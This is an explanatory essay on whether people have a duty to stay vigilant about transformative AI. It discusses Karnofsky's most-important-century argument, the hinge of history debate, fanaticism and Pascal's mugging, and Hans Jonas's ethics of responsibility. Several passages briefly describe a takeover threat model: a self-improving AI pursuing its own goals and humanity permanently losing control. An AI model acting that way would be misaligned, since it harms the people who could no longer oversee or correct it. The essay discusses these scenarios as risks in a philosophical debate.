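# The duty to stay vigilant in a period of transformative technology, and the objections to it

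## What is the call to vigilance, and what does it assume?

The call to vigilance is an appeal to take seriously the possibility that the present is a turning point in history, to keep watching events and to be ready to act, even though nobody can yet say with much confidence which actions would help. The phrase comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In September 2021 he used it as the title of the last post in a series on his blog, Cold Takes. He had argued in the series that artificial intelligence could make the 21st century the most important in human history. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan had made similar claims about the present age decades earlier.

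Transformative technology changes human life about as much as agriculture or industry did, and the main candidate at present is advanced AI. A pivotal period is a time when events or choices have unusually large and lasting effects on the future, whether or not anyone living through it can tell. Vigilance means paying sustained attention to a possible turning point and being ready to act when a good action becomes clear. It doesn't require alarm or dramatic action today.

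### The essay and its mood

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky sought attention for a neglected problem but explained that he could not end with the usual advice on what to do about it, because too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would harm.

Karnofsky had described the difficulty in the preceding post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, in terms of two frames. People in the "caution" frame fear that someone will build very powerful AI too quickly and carelessly, so they tend to favour slower development and better relations between the major powers. People in the "competition" frame care more about who builds it first, so they tend to favour speeding up the countries or companies they trust, and often a more adversarial foreign policy. Founding a new AI laboratory can therefore look important in one frame and harmful in the other.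 Karnofsky took both frames seriously, though he thought most people would overrate competition.

Much depends on how hard it is to solve the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. He thought that with experts disagreeing this much, no one could relax even if a trillion dollars went to the right place.

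This is why the final essay has a mood that Karnofsky called "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". Someone who hears that a company could be worth a billion dollars can reasonably cheer and get to work, but he thought that someone who hears this could be the most important century should feel slightly sick and sit down to think. He warned readers against rushing to "do something" and then moving on. He advised them to take whatever robustly good actions they could find, meaning actions that look helpful under most plausible views of what is coming, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later.

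Karnofsky also compared the world to an aeroplane accelerating down a runway. The passengers do not know why it is moving so fast or where it is going, and Karnofsky did not claim to know the destination either. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, his own summary of the argument, the passengers discuss how to wear their seatbelts comfortably and whose fault the engine noise is.

The practical confusion has since eased, at least by Karnofsky's account. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen, many of them with clear goals and deliverables. He rated humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0 out of 10. By then he worked at the AI company Anthropic, and he has a large financial stake in it because his wife is a co-founder. The original reason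 for offering vigilance instead of a plan is now weaker, though mainly for people able to work on projects like those he listed.

### What the series claimed

The argument behind the essay starts from Karnofsky's view that enough technological progress could eventually produce a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. His main illustration is "digital people", conscious beings made of software, whom others could copy, run at different speeds or reset. Such a civilisation might be free of disease and poverty, but it might also give a few people absolute power over everyone else.

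Karnofsky uses an argument about economic growth to answer people who accept that something like this could happen one day but see no reason to think about it now. For most of history, he says, more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. That loop broke about two centuries ago, when additional wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. It could be restored by AI that can do the work of invention, which Karnofsky named PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Resources would pay for more AI systems, the systems would produce more ideas, and the ideas would bring in more resources. Standard growth models imply that productivity would go to infinity within this century if a technology fully automated innovation. Physical limits rule out the literal result, but the models suggest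 that changes people expect in the distant future could come far sooner.

The last step in the argument is that people alive during the transition could shape what follows. If the first digital people quickly make vast numbers of copies of themselves, who they are and what conditions they live under may matter for a very long time. If AI systems with goals of their own spread instead, humans may permanently stop being the main force in events. Karnofsky did not say which outcome would occur, and his case requires only that several remain possible.

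In *AI Timelines*, another post in the series, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He estimated a more than 10% chance of it by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A survey of AI researchers gave similar numbers, as did an estimate based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain. A simpler method, based only on how long people had been trying and how much they had invested, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky admitted that none of these estimates had the backing of an established field of experts.

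The forecasts show what a careful advocate believed in 2021. Some later ones put major changes much closer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Others expect a longer wait. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Neither milestone is the same as Karnofsky's, so the dates are not directly comparable.

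### Parfit, Sagan and value lock-in

Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever, and would soon give people even greater power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

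The claim that we live at the most important or influential time in history is now called the hinge of history hypothesis. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collected Parfit's statements of the claim and found almost no argument in them. The one exception is a 2015 talk, in which Parfit reasoned that the danger would fall once people had settled other worlds, since an asteroid could then no longer kill everyone. Parfit's remarks explain much about the idea's origin but add little evidence for it.

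Sagan (1994) made a fuller case in *Pale Blue Dot*. He observed that humans had become the first species able to wipe itself out at almost the same time as they became the first able to travel to other planets. He imagined many civilisations reaching this stage. Some would limit what their members may do with the new powers and pass safely through what he called "the time of perils", while others would perish. A time of perils in this sense is a period of unusually high risk of human extinction, followed by lower risk if humanity survives. "Our leverage on the future is high just now", Sagan wrote, and he estimated that a visitor dropped at random into the Earth's history would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving at this moment.

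As MacAskill points out, the argument depends on the word "unusually". If the risk of extinction stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may matter more. And if nobody can lower the risk, knowing about the time of perils doesn't help people decide what to do.

Another argument for the same conclusion is based on value lock-in, a state in which the values of those in control at one time persist indefinitely. MacAskill associates this view mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In their scenario, someone builds an AI system that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Within days or weeks, the system may be more intelligent than humanity combined. If people have managed to align it with human values, those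 values determine how the resources of the accessible universe are used. Otherwise, the system's own goals do. Humanity can therefore survive the transition and still lose any further say in the future, a failure that Sagan's account leaves out.

MacAskill notes that both views depend on an impartial and longtermist outlook. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. Someone who rejects it may still care about extinction or tyranny in the coming decades, but would have less reason to rank this century against all the others.

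### Four claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between four claims:

1. Technology will transform human life soon.
2. The present period is pivotal.
3. The present period is the most important there will ever be.
4. People alive now have a duty to be vigilant.

Someone can accept all of these except the claim that our period is the most important ever. Suppose a civil servant expects AI to remake the economy within twenty years, and believes that the laws governments pass in those years will shape life for centuries. She also suspects that people in the year 3000 will face a weightier decision, perhaps about how to settle other stars, so she ranks this century second or tenth in importance. She still has whatever reason she had to pay attention to the laws being passed now.

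A reader raised this point in a comment on *The Most Important Century: The Animation*, a video script based on the series. The reader asked whether it would affect our choices if this turned out to be "only the 17th most important century". Karnofsky's position is close to the civil servant's. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he says he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call. He would still think the general idea of the series was right in an important way if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

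In the same post, Karnofsky separated two senses of the phrase and was sure of neither. This could be the most important century for humanity, because it offers humans their best chance to influence whatever comes after them. He gave that at least a 50% chance if something like PASTA arrives this century. It could also be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which would require a good deal of value lock-in, and he gave that at least a 25% chance under the same condition. Combined with his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, these become overall chances of at least one in three and one in six.

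MacAskill thinks it matters whether ours is the most influential time. If a later time will be more influential, people who want to do the most good could save their money and pass it on to that time. He adds that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky scenario implies that ours is the most important time ever, so anyone who doubts that has to doubt the scenario too. Both points are fair, but they are about how to spend money and which story about AI to believe. The civil servant still has to read this year's bills, because she can't pass that job on to a later time as she could her savings.

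The other claims also don't follow from one another. A technology might transform daily life while nobody has much power over the long-run result, which would make the period dramatic but not pivotal. And a period might be pivotal without everyone in it having a duty, since many people have no way to affect what happens.

### Pivotal and influential

MacAskill's measure of how influential a time is takes people's means and knowledge into account. It is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it for later. To explain how an influential time differs from a pivotal one, he describes a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but was in no position to know it. Suppose that future depended on which side of a river a small band chose to settle. The time would be pivotal because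 the choice had enormous consequences, but it would not be influential, because the hunter-gatherer had no way of telling which bank was better and so could not have done any expected good, however much effort they made.

People can thus fail to be influential because they have no unusually good opportunities or because they don't understand the ones they have. They may also lack access to opportunities. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic who could not reach the opportunities of an influential age even if they existed, and he concludes that the measure should apply to particular people at particular times.

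Sagan's book gives an example of a period changing from one condition to the other. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists didn't discover that these gases attack the ozone layer until 1974. For some forty years, people who made and used them were affecting the whole planet without knowing it. After the discovery they could act, and fifteen years later a worldwide ban on production was coming into force.

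Karnofsky's essay makes most sense as a response to this kind of gap. In 2021 he was fairly confident that the century was pivotal, but much less confident that anyone knew how to act on that. He wrote that people living now could have a huge impact on those to come if they understood the situation well enough to find helpful actions. The hunter-gatherer had no such prospect. Vigilance is worthwhile only where paying attention has a reasonable chance of producing knowledge in time, as it did in the CFC case.

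The distinction also affects what it would take to refute the hinge of history hypothesis. MacAskill, who thinks the hypothesis is probably false, states it as the claim that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this is a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when the survival of the species is especially uncertain, whereas MacAskill's wording assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, Mogensen argues, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would already know that it was not going to happen. Someone can therefore reject MacAskill's version and still agree with Parfit that the next few centuries are the dangerous ones.

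## Why would a mere chance of living at a turning point create a duty?

The civil servant who reads this year's bills doesn't know that she is living through a pivotal period. She only thinks she might be. One argument for vigilance starts from that "might" and from how much would be at stake if it were true:

1. There is a non-negligible chance that the present period is pivotal.
2. If it is, what people do now will have large and lasting effects, good or bad.
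3. People who pay attention have some chance of acting better than they otherwise would.
4. Paying attention costs them little.
5. Therefore, people have a duty to pay attention.

Karnofsky makes the claims about probability and effects outright. In the collected Cold Takes series, *The Most Important Century*, he writes that the coming transition could go many different ways and that "we have a chance to affect that". He also comes close to saying that attention helps. He thinks the world is very short of people who take both rapid change and the alignment problem seriously, and he expects such people to be well placed to help once it is clearer what to do, especially if they work in AI labs or governments. At the end of *Call to Vigilance*, he asks readers to send him their skills and interests on a form, because he often needed a particular kind of person and didn't know who was out there.

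He says much less about the time and effort involved. Filling in a form takes minutes and learning about AI takes evenings, but he also suggests moving one's career in a more relevant direction, which can take years. He is advising readers whom the series has already convinced, and he never claims that anyone has a duty. The premise that vigilance takes little effort and the conclusion that it is a duty are therefore reconstructions, and the step from "this is worth doing" to "you ought to do it" needs its own defence.

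### A worked example

Vigilance is worth its cost when

(chance that the period is pivotal) × (chance that attention improves the decision) × (gain from the better decision) > cost of attention.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the civil servant works in a country of 10 million people and spends two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year, learning what AI can do. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the period is pivotal. If it is, her reading has a one in 1,000 chance of improving an important law, perhaps because she spots a clause that would give one company permanent control of a public service. The better law is worth one hour to each inhabitant, or 10 million hours. The expected gain is 10% × 1/1,000 × 10 million, which is 1,000 hours, or ten times what she spends. Her reading is therefore worthwhile even if each person gains only an hour, which is tiny for a decision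 that could shape centuries.

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Chance that the period is pivotal falls to 1% | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Chance that attention helps falls to 1 in 100,000 | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Gain rises to 100 hours per person | 100,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Gain falls to six minutes per person | 100 hours | 100 hours |
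| She works on it full time | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The last row assumes that working full time makes her no more likely to help, which is probably too pessimistic. Even so, it shows that an argument for two hours a week doesn't automatically justify a new career.

Dividing any of the three factors by ten divides the expected gain by ten, but a reasonable person's estimate could be further off for some factors than for others. Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century is about 67 times a sceptic's 1%. The chance that attention improves a decision varies far more. It might be one in 100 for the minister who writes the law and practically zero for a prisoner who has no vote and nobody to write to.

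Attention can also make decisions worse. Someone might read a lot about AI, conclude that her country must win a race to build it, and do damage she wouldn't have done if she had read nothing. Suppose the civil servant's reading has a one in 1,000 chance of improving the law and a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of making it worse by the same amount. Her expected gain drops from 1,000 hours to 100, and she only breaks even. If the two chances are equal, she gains nothing on average, however high the stakes. The result therefore depends mainly on whether attention does more good than harm, which is also the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

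### Later turning points and people alive now

The calculation doesn't depend on how important other centuries are, so it still holds if the civil servant ranks hers second or tenth. Karnofsky joked on Cold Takes that several claims to live in the most important period "could all be right". The first bacteria might have claimed the most important 5-billion-year period, someone in the Scientific Revolution the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 the most important decade.

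The argument doesn't require concern for distant generations either. The example counted only people now living in one country, and the stakes could be much higher without counting future generations. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* doubts most predictions of imminent doom, but reluctantly puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at perhaps 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A reader who criticised other parts of the essay agreed that people should care about such risks whatever they think of longtermism.

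This version, which appeals to people who care only about those now alive, works only if the change may come within their lifetimes. Karnofsky's growth argument implies that it may, and in a guide on Cold Takes he concludes that the stranger risks of AI aren't necessarily "long-run" ones. Some sceptics of the short forecasts also expect the change within a lifetime. In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blogger who thinks people overestimate AI's near-term impact sees a strong case that AI able to do almost anything people can do will arrive within 50 years, by which time someone who is 25 now would be 75. He wants people to monitor progress and build institutions that can cope with it.

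### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The gain in the calculation has no upper limit, so anyone can make vigilance look worthwhile, however small the probability, by imagining a large enough future. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept such calculations even when the probability is tiny.

Bostrom (2009) illustrates the problem in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He always maximises expected utility, so he hands over the wallet.

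Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* adapts the Pascal's mugger story to challenge concern for the future of humanity. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is coming and that only the brewery that makes his beer can produce the vaccine. The brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the descendant should buy the stranger a pint. The descendant gives this story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, but ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The stranger then points out that everything the descendant does has some minute chance of ending humanity. He might, for example, crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war while on his way to the shops, so he will have to "maintain constant vigilance" for the rest of his life. If the argument from stakes leads to that kind of vigilance, most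 people would rightly reject it.

Some philosophers accept the fanatical conclusion. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours the bednets.

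Wilkinson then offers an argument that doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value. Someone who could save one life for certain is offered a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives instead, which looks like an excellent trade. They then give up another millionth of the remaining probability for vastly more lives, and keep going. After about 14 million trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, although every trade looked like an improvement. To avoid concluding that this tiny chance is better than saving one life for certain, someone has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Wilkinson concedes that refusing a trade may seem only a minor drawback, but he thinks his later arguments are stronger. One of them is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that they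 can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* proposes a middle position, in which people may decline to rank the tiny chance against the certain good.

The case for vigilance doesn't depend on this dispute, because it doesn't need such tiny probabilities. The civil servant's chance of improving a pivotal decision is 10% of one in 1,000, or one in 10,000. Several thinkers have proposed thresholds below which people may ignore a chance. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Buffon chose one in 10,000 and Condorcet one in 144,768. The modern philosopher Bradley Monton chose one in 2 quadrillion. The civil servant's chance equals Buffon's threshold and is well above the other two.

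People also prepare for much less likely events without anyone calling them fanatics. Before each flight, pilots plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an engine fails on roughly one flight in 10,000 to 100,000, and hardly any of those failures end in a fatal crash. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of an impact is only one in a million to one in 10 million per century. People tend to ignore risks they should take seriously. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

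Karnofsky doesn't rely on tiny chances either. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he mentions the idea that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might justify much of the same work, but says he isn't sure it would. He bases his case on "a really good chance" that we live in that century.

But the claim that the chance is non-negligible needs support. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that the 1% can't just be assumed. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such stories about the future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they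 can't all be true. Thorstad thinks the strong version of the time of perils also needs much more evidence, because it requires extinction risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and then stay low for perhaps a billion years.

Yetter-Chappell answered that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols. Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for the probability. Thorstad's criticism is strongest against arguments that depend on an enormous future. The civil servant's calculation works even if a better law saves each of her fellow citizens only an hour, so she doesn't need a billion safe years. She does need good reasons for a probability of around 10%, and whether the evidence provides them is a separate question.

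The muggers succeed by raising the reward whenever their victim lowers the probability. The best protection is to count only gains for which there is some evidence. Similarly, Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, which can justify treating their probability as zero. It is reasonable to decline vigilance if it looks worthwhile only after someone has added 10⁵⁰ future people to the calculation.

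### One person among millions

A civil servant may get to improve a law, but most people never will. They could reasonably say that the future will be the same whether or not they pay attention.

Voting faces the same objection. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and one of them has a five in 10 million chance of deciding the election. (*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a range of 1/N to 10/N for N voters.) Suppose also that in a pivotal period the better government would be worth 100 hours to each voter, or a billion hours altogether. Her vote is then worth 500 hours in expectation if the period is pivotal, and 50 hours if there is a 10% chance that it is. If following the subject has a 5% chance of moving her to the better side, doing so is worth two and a half hours. On these numbers, which are also illustrative, she has a reason to spend an evening on the subject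 before an election.

Doubling the electorate halves a voter's chance of deciding the result but doubles the number of people who benefit if she does, so the expected benefit of her vote stays the same. Her overall chance of making a difference is only one in 400 million, well below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. A reader replying to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* explained that this needn't matter, because we understand how votes add up and so have good grounds for the tiny probability, whereas nobody has such grounds for believing the mugger's promise.

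According to the same summary, Kosonen thinks people should instead consider the chance that they make a difference together, and that this chance isn't negligible. For example, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If a donor gives $1,000 of that, her share of the chance is one in 100 billion. The donor might object that she controls only her own $1,000, so the billion is irrelevant to her decision.

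But people could excuse almost anything by splitting its risk into small enough pieces. By the same essay's rough estimate, the chance of serious injury from crossing a road once without looking is about eight in a million. People still look, because they cross roads thousands of times and the risk adds up.

These replies show that small contributions count, but not that everyone has one to make. If someone's attention never affects a vote, a conversation, a donation or a piece of work, the objection is correct and their vigilance achieves nothing.

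### Wise or obligatory?

Even if vigilance has a real expected benefit, it may be only a good bet, and people are usually free to turn down good bets. Someone who never exercises is unwise but hardly wrongs anyone. A defender of the duty has to explain why ignoring AI is different.

Thorstad quotes a principle from Greaves and MacAskill that could explain such a duty. It holds that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose an option close to the best available, provided that it requires no serious wrongdoing and only minor personal sacrifice. Vigilance easily meets these conditions, since reading about a technology wrongs no one and takes a few evenings.

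But the principle may require much more than vigilance. If the civil servant could do far more good by moving to a job in AI policy, and wouldn't mind the move much, the principle implies she ought to move. Thorstad also points out that the principle applies only when the best options are much better than the others, and every doubtful assumption narrows the gap. The civil servant's expected gain is ten times what she gives up, so the principle may apply to her. The voter gets two and a half hours' worth of good from an evening's reading, which is a reason to do it but a weak basis for blaming her if she doesn't.

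A less demanding argument starts from ordinary duties of care. A pilot who skips the plan for engine failure will almost certainly land safely, but she has still wronged her passengers, because they depend on her and she exposed them to a risk she could have reduced in a few minutes. A passenger who ignores the safety card is probably unwise too, but he has mostly been careless about his own safety and hasn't failed in a clear duty to other people.

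The civil servant is in much the same position as the pilot if she drafts laws on AI without finding out what it may do. So is an engineer who trains a powerful model. The voter also owes it to her fellow citizens to learn about AI, because her vote affects them, though an evening's reading may be enough. For someone with no influence over the outcome, high stakes may make the subject worth following, but they don't create a duty to follow it.

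## Is it wrong to remain ignorant of what powerful technology may do?

A pilot owes her passengers a plan for engine failure because she controls their aircraft, and this is clear without calculating probabilities. Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born American philosopher, argued more generally that people with the power to affect others far away and far in the future must find out what effects their actions may have, and that modern technology has given this power to whole societies.

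### From neighbours to the whole planet

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at human beings, who cross the sea in winter, net fish and plough the soil year after year, but it also calls the earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas thought people saw themselves this way for most of history. They believed they could do a great deal of harm to one another, but none to nature as a whole.

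Traditional ethics suited that world. Rules such as "love thy neighbour" concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other. Following them takes only ordinary knowledge, and Kant even claimed that someone with no experience of the world could tell how to act rightly. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended effects of a well-meant and well-considered act.

Jonas argued that modern technology has undermined the old assumption that the effects that matter are near and easy to foresee. The effects of technology can spread across the planet, last for generations and be impossible to reverse. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation unlike the one before, and past experience becomes a poor guide. The chemists who developed CFCs, for example, wanted a safer gas for refrigerators, and by every traditional standard they were doing good work.

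Jonas concluded that knowledge had become "a prime duty beyond anything claimed for it heretofore", and that it must match the scale of what people's actions cause. He wrote that ignorance no longer provides an alibi. But he admitted that knowledge will never fully match that scale, because people learn to make things faster than they learn to predict what those things will do. The duty to know therefore includes a duty to recognise what one doesn't know, and Jonas thought that ignorance of the ultimate consequences was itself a reason for restraint.

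Unlike the argument from stakes, this one doesn't require estimating how likely the present period is to be pivotal. A company that puts a new chemical into a city's water has to find out what the chemical does to people, even in an ordinary century.

It is less clear who has the duty. Jonas's new imperative was to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", and he addressed it to public policy, not private conduct. He thought effects on this scale usually come only from the combined actions of a society. But a society can't find anything out unless someone does the work, so a collective duty to find out has to be assigned to specific people.

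Jonas also had to explain why anyone owes future people a world to live in. He conceded that there is no logical contradiction in wanting a good life now even if it means the end of humanity, so Kant's test of consistency doesn't rule it out. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he looked for an answer in nature. He argued that living things have purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without. Since only humans can take responsibility for other living things, he concluded that they must make sure beings capable of responsibility continue to exist.

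The metaphysical foundation of Hans Jonas's theory is its weakest part. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that his starting point exploits a "spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, adds that Jonas relied on a rational metaphysics without really showing that one is possible. But the duty to know doesn't need this foundation, because anyone who thinks it wrong to injure people through carelessness already has a reason to find out what a powerful technology may do to them.

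### Picturing the effects and being moved by them

The book's second chapter turns the general duty into two more specific ones. People must picture the long-range effects of their actions, and they must let themselves be moved by what they picture.

To help people picture the future, Jonas wanted a "comparative futurology", a science that would work out where different technologies might lead. He thought its forecasts could be useful even when too uncertain to count as predictions, because they can show people what they value. One example in his lecture was giving schoolchildren drugs to make them willing to learn. A parent who recoils from this may realise for the first time how much she values children learning from their own curiosity, even if no school ever adopts the plan.

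Jonas called the method the "heuristics of fear". Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, traces "heuristic" to the Greek word for discovering and suggests that Jonas mainly meant it in this older sense. In this sense, fear helps us discover what we would hate to lose. As Jonas put it, "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want."

Günther Anders, another German philosopher, had already described why picturing the effects of technology is so hard. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he wrote of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. His main example was the atomic bomb. A crew can kill a hundred thousand people in one flight, but nobody can picture or mourn that many deaths. Anders thought that people of his time feared too little, and that they should deliberately exercise their imaginations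 to better grasp what their machines could do.

Anders and Jonas described different failures. The chemists who developed CFCs didn't know that they would damage the ozone layer, which later research showed. A bomb designer may have a precise estimate of how many people his bomb would kill and still feel nothing about it, and more information won't change that. Jonas's duty to be moved is meant to correct this second failure.

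Jonas observed that fear comes without effort when a danger is close enough to hit us but "fails us towards the more distant prospects". People have no ties of affection to those who will live in 300 years, and won't share their fate. He therefore argued that people must teach themselves to feel the possible calamities of future generations. He called the result "a spiritual sort of fear", in contrast to the fear that seizes someone facing a violent death.

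A natural objection is that nobody can feel an emotion on command, so nobody can have a duty to feel one. Ferguson answers that the duty is to use one's imagination, which people can do at will. For example, a driver who once narrowly avoided a crash at a junction can choose to remember it whenever she returns there, and she slows down even when the memory doesn't frighten her.

Ferguson is less sure that people need to be afraid, since reasoned argument can also persuade them to take future generations into account. An official can design a sound pension scheme for people who aren't yet born without fearing for them. Jonas would probably have said that argument alone is too weak to overcome habit, but he offered little evidence for this psychological claim. The duty to be moved is more convincing as a remedy for people who feel nothing when they read the figures than as an obligation on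 everyone.

### Is fear a good guide?

People often fear the wrong things. An engineer influenced by films about robot uprisings might check her system for signs of rebellion and overlook an ordinary fault that makes it recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. Ferguson quotes Aristotle's comparison of hot-tempered people to dogs that bark at a knock before finding out whether it is a friend.

Jonas accepted much of this. He wrote that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves it, and he called the heuristics of fear a useful "first word" in the search for goodness but not the last. According to *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), he also held that fear must not grow until it paralyses action. Ferguson replies that Jonas gave little guidance on how to turn fear into something useful. Whether fear tends to sharpen or spoil people's judgement is a question for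 psychology, but either way it is safer to use fear to decide what to investigate than to draw conclusions from it. The engineer's nightmare about rebellion is a good reason to run a test, though it doesn't justify assuming the result.

Fear also gives power to whoever arouses it. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make faraway dangers seem close, so that citizens would guard the constitution like sentries on night duty. A ruler could use the same advice to guard his own position. Jonas's readers have had particular reason to worry, because he wrote that "a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might cope with an ecological crisis better than liberal democracy could. Dinneen and Franzini Tibaldeo read such passages as warnings to act before tyranny became the only option left. But Ferguson cites Jonas's memoirs, where Jonas still insisted that survival would require some limits on freedom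 and did little to distance himself from the charge. In any case, the duty to know does not support tyranny, because a government that could silence its critics would find it harder to learn what its technology was doing.

### Putting the bad forecast first

Because knowledge of the distant future will always be incomplete, Jonas's rule was to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Under this rule, when experts disagree as widely as those in Karnofsky's survey, people should act as if the pessimists may well be right.

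The rule rests on Jonas's view that people must never stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He didn't expect them to stop taking chances, since nearly every action involves some risk. On this view, an investor may risk her savings on a new technology but not the human race, however large the expected profit.

Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas was not a pessimist, since he wanted people to prophesy doom in order "to avert" it. Jonas accepted that hope and daring should lead in some periods, though he didn't think his own was one of them. One difficulty is that a warning people heed can look exactly like a false alarm. If governments ban a gas and the ozone layer survives, someone who doesn't know the chemistry may conclude that there was never any danger.

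Jonas's rule is also open to the demand made by the stranger in Balfour's pub story, who wanted a pint in return for saving the human race. Bertrand Guillaume explains that the mere possibility of the worst case was enough for Jonas, so the stranger doesn't even need to do any arithmetic. Jonas has a partial defence, because he wanted the forecasts to come from scientists. That defence would be stronger if he had also required some evidence that the catastrophe could really happen before it took priority over everything else.

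A different objection comes from debates about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before the scientific evidence is conclusive. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Strict rules for approving medicines, for example, protect patients from harmful drugs but also delay drugs that would have saved lives. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

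Jonas's rule differs somewhat from the precautionary principle. Bertrand Guillaume points out that precautionary measures are provisional, and that governments are supposed to adjust them as the science improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and treated restraint as a permanent moral obligation. His rule is therefore more rigid, but also narrower. A delayed medicine is a serious loss but doesn't endanger humanity, so it can't outweigh something that does.

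That answers Sunstein only when just one of the options endangers humanity. Suppose a government has to decide whether to halt research on advanced AI. Some advisers warn that people could permanently lose control of the systems if the research continues. Others warn that without such systems nobody will be able to stop an engineered plague. Both groups predict the worst, so the instruction to believe the worst doesn't help the government choose. It has to find out which danger is more likely and which it can do more about.

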